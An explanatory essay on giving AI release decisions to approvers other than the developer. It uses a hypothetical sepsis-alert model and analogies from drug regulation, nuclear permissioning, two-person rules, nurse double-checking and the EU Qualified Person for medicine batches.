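# Separating release authority from the developers of safety-critical AI systems

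## What is release authority, and why take it away from the developer?

Release authority is the power to decide that an AI model, or a changed version of one, may go into use. The company that trains and tests a model usually also decides when to release it to the public. By contrast, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States without regulatory approval, and a British nuclear operator must often get its regulator's permission before starting hazardous work. Proposals to separate release authority from AI developers would similarly require developers to get consent from an approver before release, meaning a person or body other than the team that built the system.

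The proposals concern safety-critical systems, meaning systems whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. The term clearly covers specialised AI, such as software that drives a car or warns a nurse of an infection. It covers frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most advanced capabilities of their time, less obviously, because most of what people do with them is harmless. They belong here because the same models can also be dangerous. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) sets narrow systems aside and lists the dangers peculiar to frontier models, including large-scale cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Some of this is no longer speculative. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes that models have found and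 exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission.

People can name a specialised system's failures beforehand and count them, for example as infections missed per thousand patients. Nobody has a full list of the ways a frontier model could fail, and Ball and Ramakrishnan call the nature of the dangerous properties "murky and contested". Aircraft and medicines already need certification before use. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that every safety-critical technology other than AI does, but this is too sweeping, since its examples include capital rules for financial instruments.

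### Four acts in one release

"Shipping" a model covers four separate acts: building the system, testing it, deciding from the test results whether it may ship, and technically enabling the release. Enabling the release means loading the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up a model) onto the servers that customers use, or posting them for download. Release authority is only the power to decide. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats the deployment decision as a separate step, which determines whether, how and under what conditions a system becomes available.

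Suppose a company sells forty hospitals a model that reads patients' records and alerts a nurse when a patient is likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses complain about false alarms, so a team of eight retrains the model. The same team then tests the new version on old records they had set aside for testing. False alarms fall by a third, but among dialysis patients the new version misses 7 of 50 sepsis cases, where the old one missed 4. The team leader decides the difference is noise and approves the release, and an engineer on the team installs the new version on the company's server. The team members have not behaved badly, but nurses in all forty hospitals are using the new version by the next morning, before anyone outside the team has seen the seven missed cases.

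The company could hand any of the four acts to someone else. It could hand over building the model by buying the retrained version from another firm, or hand over testing by sending the new version to an outside laboratory. Some frontier developers already do something similar. According to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, the nonprofit METR gets access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before deployment. A university hospital might test the new version on 300 dialysis cases instead of 50. That would be much better evidence, but the team leader would still read it and decide whether to release the model.

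The company could give the decision to, say, a medical safety officer who does not report to the team leader, or a law could give it to a regulator. Moving it up the company's own hierarchy is only a partial fix, because senior leaders also answer for the product's success. For example, Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has senior leadership review the report on safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision". The same evaluation scored Amazon at 10% on whether it has designated people to advise and challenge management on risk.

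The job of enabling a new version can also move to an operations group that installs only versions the approver has approved. Otherwise the approver has to rely on the engineer to wait for an answer. How much this matters depends on the form of release. Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance* distinguishes hosted access, where the provider keeps the model on machines it controls and can restrict its use, from releases that hand over the weights. The sepsis company can restore the old version on Friday afternoon, but it could not recall weights that other people had downloaded.

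The hospitals also hold a different kind of authority. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes who may release a capability from who may authorise a concrete action inside an organisation that uses it. A hospital can require a doctor to see the patient before an alert leads to antibiotics, but this does not give it control over which version of the model produces the alert.

### From advice to a key

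The table lists ways to give outsiders a say in the release decision, in order of strength. They range from very weak arrangements to nearly physical controls.

| Arrangement | What the approver can do | What happens if the approver stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Give an opinion that the developer may ignore | The release goes ahead |
| Audit | Examine the system or the company and write a report | The release goes ahead without a report |
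| Review window | Examine the model for a fixed period before release | The release waits for the period to end, then goes ahead |
| Veto | Block a release that would otherwise go ahead | The release goes ahead |
| Positive approval | Give or withhold a consent that the rules require | The release may not go ahead |
| Cryptographic key | Sign the approved version with a secret key that only the approver holds | Machines that check for the signature will not run the model |

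Even a thorough audit may not stop a release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors verify developers' safety claims using secure access to non-public information. It also notes that developers can currently exert substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use such information. Because AI systems change constantly, an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

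If a regulator does nothing, a product can be released under a veto system but not under one that requires approval. American drug law has used both. Before 1962, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in a 1973 case about pills made from citrus extract, an application to market a new drug took effect automatically unless the government issued an order against it. Congress then amended the law to require affirmative approval. *Part III*, a chapter of FDA's own history, links the 1962 law to thalidomide, a sedative that the agency had never approved and that left thousands of newborns abroad with severe deformities. Today the U.S. Code section *New drugs* (2016) forbids anyone to put a new drug on the interstate market unless an approval is in effect. The version that the Court quoted gave the agency 180 days to approve an application or offer a hearing, but the application was not automatically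 approved if the agency missed that deadline.

Drug trials, one stage earlier, still follow the older logic. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), permission to test a drug on people takes effect thirty days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency imposes a hold. Without that veto, the review window would give the agency time to find a problem but no power to act on it.

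The choice of default matters most when the approver is short of staff. If the approver only has a veto, releases it has no time to review go ahead, but if its approval is required, they wait.

At Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), whether work needs the regulator's approval depends on the hazard. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) describes "hold points", beyond which an operator may not proceed until the regulator releases the work. For some other proposals, ONR may only acknowledge receipt, and the operator may then infer that it can proceed. ONR must still send a letter in these cases, but it doesn't have to judge the proposal. The strength of ONR's powers also depends on where they come from. Ignoring a statutory power is an offence. Other powers exist only in operators' own procedures and have no statutory basis, though ONR can fall back on its statutory powers.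 A veto that an AI company grants through its own policy resembles these procedural powers, but often has no statute to back it up.

Proposals for positive approval of AI usually involve a licensing agency. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) models its agency on the US regulators of aviation, drugs and nuclear power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" at which a regulator would eventually authorise potentially high-risk models on the basis of independent tests. If the results fell short, the regulator could require more tests, safeguards or training, so a refusal would often be temporary. A signing key adds technical enforcement to the legal prohibition. A company could break the law and pay the fine, but it could not load an unsigned model on a server that checks signatures. A stolen copy of the weights would still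 run on a server without that check.

### The argument from conflict of interest

The first reason to separate release authority from developers is that they gain from releasing the system. A new model brings in income only once it is released, and a rival may release one first. The sepsis team's gain is smaller but more immediate, because the complaints stop and the hospitals renew their contracts. Bank regulators treat such incentives as a routine concern. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), which does not cover generative AI, identifies the differing incentives of the groups that develop and validate a bank's models as a potential conflict of interest.

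Part of the harm falls on people other than the developer. The dialysis patient did not choose the model and has probably never heard of it. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that outsiders bear the risks of systems they can do little to scrutinise. If a developer bore all the harm itself, self-interest would make it careful and an approver would have little to add.

The evidence of danger is also ambiguous, so it matters who interprets it. A rise from four missed cases to seven in a sample of fifty could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real fault in the new version. The problem is worse for frontier models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to provoke failures, regularly misses them before deployment, so organisations must decide with only partial assurance.

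Finally, people with a stake in the answer interpret ambiguity in their own favour and believe their interpretation. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party easily swayed people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' private judgements matched their public statements, which suggests that they were not lying. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction", in which professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. According to Martin's summary of an article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore on the accounting scandals of the time, very little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgement, and people fail to correct the bias even when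 they try.

The whole argument depends on this last premise, but the supporting research concerns financial auditing and partisan affiliation. The findings could plausibly extend to engineers with a release date, since a deadline also gives people a stake in one answer, but the 2010 experiments tested affiliation, not time pressure. There is also contrary evidence. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* reports that the bias vanished when the people playing auditors belonged to groups that pressed them to conform to group goals. This result is not reassuring about the sepsis team, whose group goal is to ship, but it does suggest that a testing group with strong norms of its own might judge fairly while remaining inside the company.

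If the premises hold, urging the team leader to be careful will not help much, because she already thinks she is being careful. Someone else should have a say in the release decision. The argument does not establish who that should be, but it does count against some candidates. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that a private verifier whom the developer selects and pays has a financial reason to be lenient.

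### What the developer can answer

The developer has a good argument for keeping release authority. It knows the system better than any outsider does, and it already faces lawsuits and loses customers when it makes mistakes. Even writers who favour outside checks agree that developers know more. Ziosi describes frontier companies as holding much of the relevant technical expertise, and the AI Frontiers essay reports the common view that legislators and agencies understand these systems less well than the laboratories do. An outside approver who understands a model less well may approve a dangerous one or block a harmless one.

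In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell compares the threat of lawsuits with direct regulation on four counts: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. A developer's superior knowledge of the risk favours leaving the matter to the developer, but ability to pay and the chance of escaping suit often favour regulation.

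The threat of lawsuits may not deter a developer enough when harm is hard to trace or too large to pay for. The patient who dies of sepsis after the Friday update was already ill, a nurse and a doctor stood between the model and her treatment, and her family may never learn that the software changed. Reputation has the same gap, since customers can punish only the failures they can trace. For frontier systems, the problem is the size of the harm. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with harms such as mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and the worst of these could exceed what any company is able to pay. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using both together is generally best, because the regulator lacks knowledge and the fear of lawsuits is diluted. This result comes from a theoretical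 model and doesn't measure anything about AI, but it is a reason not to assume that a developer who can be sued needs no approver.

The developer still knows the system best, and nuclear licensing offers a way to use that knowledge without leaving the decision to the developer. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* requires the operator to keep a "design authority" within its own organisation, a designated entity that understands the design and the limits of safe operation. The operator makes the case for safety, and the regulator assesses it and gives or withholds permission. Some AI developers have begun to write comparable documents, called safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe to deploy in a given setting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that the methods are immature and that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks.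 An approver who reads only the safety case also adopts the developer's interpretation of ambiguous results, which separation was supposed to correct.

To answer the reply, separation has to provide a second reviewer who sees the seven missed cases themselves rather than a summary, can tell what they might mean, and loses nothing by saying no. The Federal Reserve's guidance for banks calls this "effective challenge" and says the challenger should have enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. It also says that the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the organisation chart. The sepsis company could transfer the decision to a medical safety officer tomorrow, but if the officer never opens the dialysis file, the same model will be released on the same Friday.

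## When does a second approver catch more errors?

Under a rule called two-person integrity, a second qualified person must take part in any critical act. Armed forces have long applied it to handling nuclear weapons and top secret cryptographic keys. Requiring a second signature on an AI release is similar, but a soldier's partner mostly has to notice a forbidden act, while the medical safety officer at the sepsis company has to notice a mistake that a whole development team has made in good faith.

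### What two-person integrity guards against

The US Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) requires any team that works on a nuclear weapon to have at least two members. Each member must be certified by a programme that screens staff for reliability, know the safety requirements of the task and have finished the training. Each must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", and must stop any they see. Two people with only interim certificates may not pair up. If a lone person has had the chance to tamper with a weapon, that counts as a violation, and colleagues must report it even if nothing happened.

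The US Army manual *ATP 6-02.75* (2020) sets a similar rule for top secret cryptographic keys, since an enemy who obtained one could compromise everything it protects. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles such a key, and each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised security procedure. But if a unit is short of trained managers, the second person, though not the first, may be someone who has the security clearance but has not finished the training. That person could probably notice a colleague pocketing a key, but could hardly be expected to spot a subtle technical mistake.

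The partner can manage with so little because there is a written standard to check against. Air Force crews must perform nuclear safety procedures exactly as written, so the second person checks the first person's actions against the checklist. If the checklist is wrong, two conscientious people will make the same error. The rule's designers were worried about a deranged individual rather than a faulty checklist. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history of the practice, quotes a 1962 memorandum to President Kennedy on locks for nuclear weapons, in which the first aim is to guard against "an individual psychotic".

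The sepsis company could use the military rule to guard against an engineer installing an unapproved version at midnight. The seven missed dialysis cases are a different problem, because nobody on the team broke a procedure. An officer who reasons as the team leader did will also attribute the missed cases to chance.

Even against deliberate wrongdoing, the rule fails when one cause affects both people. Pedersen recounts the 1983 robbery of a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow, where two guards each knew part of the vault combination. An employee told the robbers which two, and the robbers poured a flammable liquid over both guards, who then gave in. Splitting the combination would have stopped one corrupt guard, but it didn't protect against a threat to both. In Belfast in 2004, a gang took hostage the relatives of two Northern Bank officials who both had keys to the vault, and the officials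 let the gang in.

### The arithmetic of two signatures

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz give a simple model of the value of a second checker. People who judge projects accept some bad ones and reject some good ones, and how many of these errors an organisation makes depends on how it combines their judgements. A project needs approval at every level in a hierarchy, but from only one unit in what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy.

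If one checker passes a project with probability p, two independent checkers both pass it with probability p². If either checker's approval is enough, the project fails only when both reject it, which happens with probability (1 − p)². It therefore passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p².

Suppose a checker passes a dangerous version of a model with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.9. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the rule matters.

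| Rule for release | Chance a dangerous version passes | Chance a safe version passes |
|---|---|---|
| One checker decides | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Two checkers, both must approve | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Two checkers, either may approve | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Three checkers, any two must approve | 0.104 | 0.972 |

Requiring both approvers to sign cuts the share of dangerous versions that get through from one in five to one in twenty-five, but it also holds back more of the safe ones. Letting either approver release a version alone is less safe than having only one approver. Allowing a developer to take a refused version to another approver has the same effect, even if nobody intended it. With three approvers to try, a dangerous version gets through almost half the time.

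The last row is the most attractive. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees, and with these numbers a committee of three that needs two votes beats the single checker on both kinds of error. The price is the time of two more people. (A threshold signature can enforce the same two-of-three rule by cryptography.)

### When both checkers make the same mistake

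All of these figures assume independence, meaning that one checker's mistake makes the other's no more likely. Let r be the correlation between the two verdicts, where 0 means independent and 1 means that the checkers always agree. The chance that both pass a project is then p² + r × p(1 − p). For the dangerous version with r at 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 0.12. The second signature still helps, but only half as much as it would if the checkers were independent. At r = 1 the chance is 0.20, the same as with one checker, so the second signature catches no additional errors.

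An approver who relies on the developer's own tests raises r. Suppose the developer's test results look clean for one in nine dangerous versions, so any approver would pass those versions. For the other eight, the results show the problem, but each approver has an independent one-in-ten chance of overlooking it. One approver then passes 1/9 + 8/9 × 0.1 = 0.20 of the dangerous versions. Two approvers together pass 1/9 + 8/9 × 0.01 = 0.12, the same share as when r = 0.5. A third would lower this only to 0.112, and adding more could never bring it below one in nine, because they would all be reading the same clean results.

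The sepsis company's test set could easily mislead in this way. Suppose the retrained model really misses 14% of sepsis cases among dialysis patients, where the old one missed 8%. A test on fifty cases will still show four or fewer misses about 15% of the time by chance, which makes the new version look no worse than the old. When that happens, even a very suspicious safety officer will find no sign of the problem in the file. A test on 300 dialysis cases from another hospital would show a miss rate of 8% or lower well under 1% of the time, and its chance errors would be independent of those in the developer's test.

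More data would not prevent every shared error. An approver who reruns a frontier developer's benchmark may expose a careless or dishonest report, but won't find a danger that the benchmark does not measure. Two reviewers who trained in the same laboratory may also have the same idea of what a dangerous model looks like. The formula does not distinguish between these causes, and r is hard to guess from an organisation chart.

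### Nurses who check each other

Hospitals are a much-studied example of second approval. On many children's wards, two nurses must verify a medicine before one of them gives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers recorded how each check was done. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared these observations with the patients' records to find errors.

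Hospital policy required a second check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses nearly always complied. But in 92.5% of these cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by announcing the dose. Only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. Where policy required the check, it made no detectable difference to the odds of an error, which were 0.89 times the odds without a full second check (uncertainty range 0.65 to 1.21). Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

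Thirty-six independent checks are far too few to show whether independent checking works. Westbrook and colleagues measured the checking that a signature rule produces on a busy ward, and it did not help. Checks were optional for another 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for one about a quarter of the time. The odds of an error in those checked doses were 0.71 times the odds in unchecked doses. Nurses who ask for a check may have a specific doubt, which may lead their colleague to look properly. More careful nurses may also ask more often, which an observational study cannot rule out.

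*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, gives a fairly clear explanation of why the required checks deteriorate. Two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine, but staff and time were short, so nurses came to use primed checking to get the signatures. One nurse said of a repeated dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An approver reviewing the fifth small update in a month would be tempted to reason the same way.

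A systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found only thirteen studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and the third reported only how often nurses complied. None of the thirteen examined harm to patients. The good-quality study that found no significant link was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which the researchers planted errors. Nurses under a double-check rule caught a wrong dose 33% of the time, compared with 9% for nurses checking alone, and caught a wrong drug every time, compared with 54%. The differences are large, but the sample was very small and the two groups handled different drugs.

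ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, a reply from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, defends judicious use of independent checks. The review does not rule this out, because a lack of good studies is not evidence that the checks fail. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, is hard to read as evidence for double-checking every drug. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that double-checked all drugs, but units with no second check were not significantly worse than those that checked everything. Units also differ in how readily they report errors.

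### Crews, automated warnings and bribes

An approver of AI systems will often work from automated test reports, and people tend to stop checking for themselves when they have an automated aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events, and they knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid gave no warning on six of a hundred events, and the students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 for those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about four times out of six. The aid still improved their performance overall, so these errors are not a reason to remove it.

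In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automated devices had missed and to follow wrong instructions. Training people about the bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. In the terms of the formula, both crew members have the same blind spot because they rely on the same warning system, much as two approvers do when they rely on the developer's test report.

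The bribery experiments instead test whether two people are harder to corrupt than one. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had players act as a briber and an official over ten rounds. The briber could send money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could refuse it, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and do the briber a favour that cost the public more than the two of them gained. In another version, two officials had to agree. They first chose separately. If their choices differed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they had a minute to exchange messages. If that didn't produce agreement, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block a corrupt one.

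If the two officials had decided independently, the chance of a corrupt deal should have fallen from p to p², as in the model of Sah and Stiglitz, but Schikora found that corruption rose. The messages suggest that this happened because talk of profit crowded out concern for the public, and because pairs were better than individuals at keeping up a profitable exchange of favours with the briber. Both officials gained from the deal, and the procedure let them persuade each other to accept it.

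*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side. It found no effect when participants played once and fewer bribes when they played repeatedly. The results conflict, and laboratory games differ from release meetings. But the second official in Schikora's design had a real veto, so the study is evidence against the view that a veto is enough. A safety officer whose bonus depends on the same launch date as the team leader's is in the same position as that official.

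### How extra guards can reduce security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, objected in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards may produce less security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists the mechanisms in Sagan's argument as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. All three have counterparts in approving AI releases.

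Adding a guard can introduce a common-mode error, a failure that defeats the whole system at once, if the new guard works for the thieves. If each guard has a 1% chance of being corrupt, and a single corrupt guard can open the gate, a group of ten has nearly a 10% chance of including a corrupt guard. Giving an outside approver a copy of a model's weights likewise adds people who could leak them.

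Social shirking means that people try less hard because someone else is also on duty. For example, the team leader skims the dialysis results because the safety officer will read them, and the officer skims them because the team has presumably read them already. This can cancel the benefit of a second approver, and it takes less shirking to do so when the two checkers' errors are correlated. Suppose a careful checker has a 0.20 chance of passing a dangerous version. If the correlation r is 0.5, two checkers will let through more dangerous versions than one careful checker once each one's chance of passing them rises above about 0.31. If their errors were independent, it would have to rise above about 0.45.

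Overcompensation happens when people respond to added protection by taking more risk. A team that trusts the approver to stop bad versions may submit rougher ones. In the example with correlated errors, two signatures let through 12% of dangerous versions instead of 20%, so if the team submits two-thirds more dangerous versions, the same number reach the hospitals as before.

Sagan's argument and most of the support for it are theoretical. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the hypotheses. The simulation shows how such a system could backfire, but not how often real ones do. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees with Sagan that guards, unlike spare parts, affect each other's performance. He adds that the same issue arises almost anywhere someone must decide how many people to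 assign to a safety-critical task.

### When the second signature is worth having

The second approver needs evidence that the developer did not select. For the sepsis model, the approver needs dialysis records from hospitals whose data the team never used, and needs to decide which groups of patients to test. For a frontier model, the approver needs to design its own tests and have enough access to the model to run them. If the approver can only read a report, r will stay high even if the approver is independent in other respects.

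The sequence of steps also matters. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's verification. An approver could likewise read the raw results and write down a verdict before opening the developer's safety case or meeting the team. Discussion is still useful afterwards because the developer may be able to explain an odd result, but any change of verdict will then be on record.

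A second approver adds little if they cannot understand the results. Suppose an approver signs 95% of dangerous versions because they look like all the others. Adding this approver to a single checker lowers the chance of a dangerous release only from 0.20 to 0.19, even if their errors are fully independent. The Air Force requires both partners to be able to detect an incorrect act. That requirement is harder to meet for AI, because the approver must recognise faults that no checklist describes.

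The two signers should also not stand to gain from the same mistake, and it matters who pays the approver. Pedersen reports that casinos have people from unrelated organisations watch the counting of money, often a cashier and a member of the state's gaming commission. US government security guidance, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, suggests rotating the people who give dual authorisation, to make collusion harder. For AI, the drawback of rotation is that a new approver knows the system less well.

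Approvers need time for each decision, so requiring a second signature probably works best for a limited number of releases that could do serious harm. If every trivial change needs one, the second approver's check is likely to be influenced by the first approver's conclusion.

A company can test whether its arrangement meets these conditions by planting faults in test versions, as the researchers planted wrong doses in the nursing simulation, and sending them through the normal process without telling the team or the officer. It can then measure what share of the faulty versions passed by the team are also passed by the officer. If each would pass 20% of faulty versions when reviewing alone, and their errors are independent, that share should be about 20%. If it is 60%, r is about 0.5, and giving the officer different evidence would help more than adding a third approver.

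## How does a pharmaceutical Qualified Person release a batch of medicine?

European medicines law already gives named experts the kind of power that the sepsis company might give its medical safety officer. A manufacturer may not release a batch of medicine for sale in the European Union without positive approval from one of these experts, called a Qualified Person, who must certify the batch. A regulator has already approved the medicine itself through a marketing authorisation, which describes how and where the company will make it and the test results each batch must achieve.

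The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) created the Qualified Person's role in its present form, and the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice, sets out the procedure. The European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of the pharmaceutical rules that will replace the directive on 25 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) explains that many of the new provisions will apply only 24 months after official publication. The compromise text from the Council of the EU keeps the Qualified Person with nearly the same duties.

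### Who may sign

A Qualified Person normally needs a four-year university course in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The European Union's directive lists twelve basic subjects that the course must cover, from analytical chemistry to toxicology. It also requires at least two years of practical experience testing medicines at an authorised manufacturer, although this period is shorter for people with longer degrees. Annex 16 adds that Qualified Persons must know in detail the steps they take responsibility for, and should be able to prove they have kept up their training.

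### From quarantine to the register

Suppose a factory in Portugal presses 300,000 blood-pressure tablets. The labelled dose is 10 mg of the active substance per tablet, and the marketing authorisation allows 9.5 to 10.5 mg. Halfway through the run the press jams, and the operators need forty minutes to restart it.

The finished tablets first go into quarantine. Under Annex 16, they must stay at the factory or be shipped, still under quarantine, to another site the regulator has approved for the purpose. The factory needs safeguards to stop anyone from moving them into saleable stock early. These can be physical, such as separate storage and labels, or electronic, such as a validated computer system.

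The Qualified Person must then be sure that the records are complete. The records must cover the whole supply chain, including the makers of the starting materials, and show that every site and manufacturing step matches the marketing authorisation. Audit reports on the sites must also be available. Annex 16 lists twenty-one such points, and the Qualified Person may delegate all of them to trained staff or outside firms. The Qualified Person must personally ensure only three things: that the factory's licence permits the certification, that any extra national requirements are met, and that the certification is entered in a register. A Qualified Person at a large factory therefore often relies on other people's checks. This is acceptable under the annex, but the Qualified Person should have continuing assurance that the reliance is justified.

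The jammed press is a deviation, meaning a departure from the approved process or from good manufacturing practice. The Qualified Person may still certify the batch if the tablets meet their registered specifications and the assessed effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. Someone must also investigate the jam thoroughly and correct its cause. If the tablets contain 9.3 mg, the Qualified Person cannot certify the batch, however good the explanation.

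The test results must therefore fall within the limits in the marketing authorisation. Staff must also have sufficiently investigated any result that is out of line with earlier batches ("out of trend"), even if it is within the limits. Under a similar rule, the sepsis team leader could not have dismissed the rise in missed dialysis cases from four to seven as noise without an investigation.

Medicines from outside the EU face a stricter check. An importer must have each batch fully analysed again in a member state, unless the EU has an agreement with the exporting country that makes this unnecessary.

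Finally, the Qualified Person certifies the batch in the register, which the European Union's directive requires the company to keep available to inspectors for at least five years. The certificate identifies the product, the batch and the destination countries, and carries the Qualified Person's name, signature and date. Moving the tablets into the warehouse's saleable stock is a separate step. If this happens at another site, that site must first receive a formal and unambiguous notice of the certification. The warehouse is like an operations group that installs only approved versions of an AI system.

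### An employee with a legal duty

The Qualified Person may be the manufacturer's employee. The directive only requires the manufacturer to have the services of at least one at all times, and a manufacturer with the right qualifications may even take the role himself. So the law allows a conflict of interest, much as aviation rules do in allowing manufacturers' employees to approve designs.

The law makes the duty personal to counter the conflict. The Qualified Person is responsible for each batch "without prejudice to his relationship" with the manufacturer, so an order from a superior is no excuse. Member states must enforce the duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. In the replacement text, a suspension covers every manufacturing authorisation concerned, which makes it harder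 for the person to keep certifying batches at another factory.

Qualified Persons have less protection when they refuse to release a batch. The Council of the EU's text requires manufacturers to give Qualified Persons the resources they need, and to tell the regulator immediately if one is replaced unexpectedly. The 2001 directive contains similar duties. A manufacturer that sacks a Qualified Person for refusing a batch will therefore attract the regulator's attention, but neither rule forbids the dismissal. National employment law may offer more protection.

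Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works, because refusals normally stay in company records and they cannot see how often Qualified Persons overrule their employers. Qualified Persons have a reason to refuse a bad batch, since signing it could end their careers, but they may also lose a promotion by refusing too often.

### A quality unit or a government laboratory

American law gives the release decision to a department. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (2019) requires each drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also reviews production records to check that staff have fully investigated any errors. Its role begins before production, because it must approve the procedures and specifications that affect the drug's quality. The firm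 must put the unit's responsibilities in writing.

A department can lose its authority without anyone formally taking it away. FDAnews reproduces an inspection finding about a company whose written procedures left out the responsible department's power to approve and reject batches. Someone outside that department had personally approved the manufacturing and quality control records for a batch of lidocaine cream, a local anaesthetic, and then released it. The sepsis team leader did much the same. In the EU, the gap would have been easier to spot because the Qualified Person's signature would have been missing.

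Many governments require a final check on vaccines and blood products that is independent of the manufacturer. *Considerations for mRNA Product Development, Regulation and Deployment Across the Lifecycle* explains that this check, called lot release, arose from concern that biological products such as vaccines vary more between batches because of their greater molecular complexity. A mistake can also affect many people. *National control laboratory independent lot testing of COVID-19 vaccines* (Rose, Stickings and colleagues, 2021) notes that one batch can contain hundreds of thousands of doses and that recipients are typically healthy.

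The best-known failure happened in the United States in April 1955, when doctors began giving children the new Salk polio vaccine. Cutter Laboratories, a Californian manufacturer, had failed to kill all the virus in some of its batches. The vaccine gave about 40,000 people polio. Most cases were mild, but about 200 people were paralysed and ten died. Manufacturers sent the government test records for the batches they wanted to sell, but did not have to report batches in which they had found live virus, so the records officials saw did not show that the process was going wrong. The government afterwards required stricter tests and evidence of consistent production, and set up a larger regulator for biological products.

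Official control existed before Cutter, which made it stricter. British batch testing goes back to a 1925 law, according to Rose and colleagues, and *Official batch control of influenza vaccines* (Kretzschmar, Muckenfuss and Pfleiderer, 2018) reports that a German government agency has controlled vaccines since 1935. In the United States today, section 610.2 of the federal drug regulations allows FDA to forbid a manufacturer to distribute a batch of a licensed biological product until the agency has released it, but only when FDA considers this necessary for safety, purity or potency.

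In the EU, member states may require an official laboratory to examine each batch of certain vaccines and blood products before sale, in addition to the manufacturer's own tests. *Independent control of COVID-19 vaccines by EU Official Control Authority Batch Release* (Milne, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. The laboratory repeats a selection of the manufacturer's tests on its own samples and reviews the manufacturer's full results. If both sets of results meet the marketing authorisation, the laboratory issues a certificate, which other member states must accept.

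The manufacturer may choose the laboratory, but only one laboratory should test any given batch, and if the batch fails, the other authorities in the network find out. A manufacturer therefore cannot quietly take a failed batch to a more lenient laboratory.

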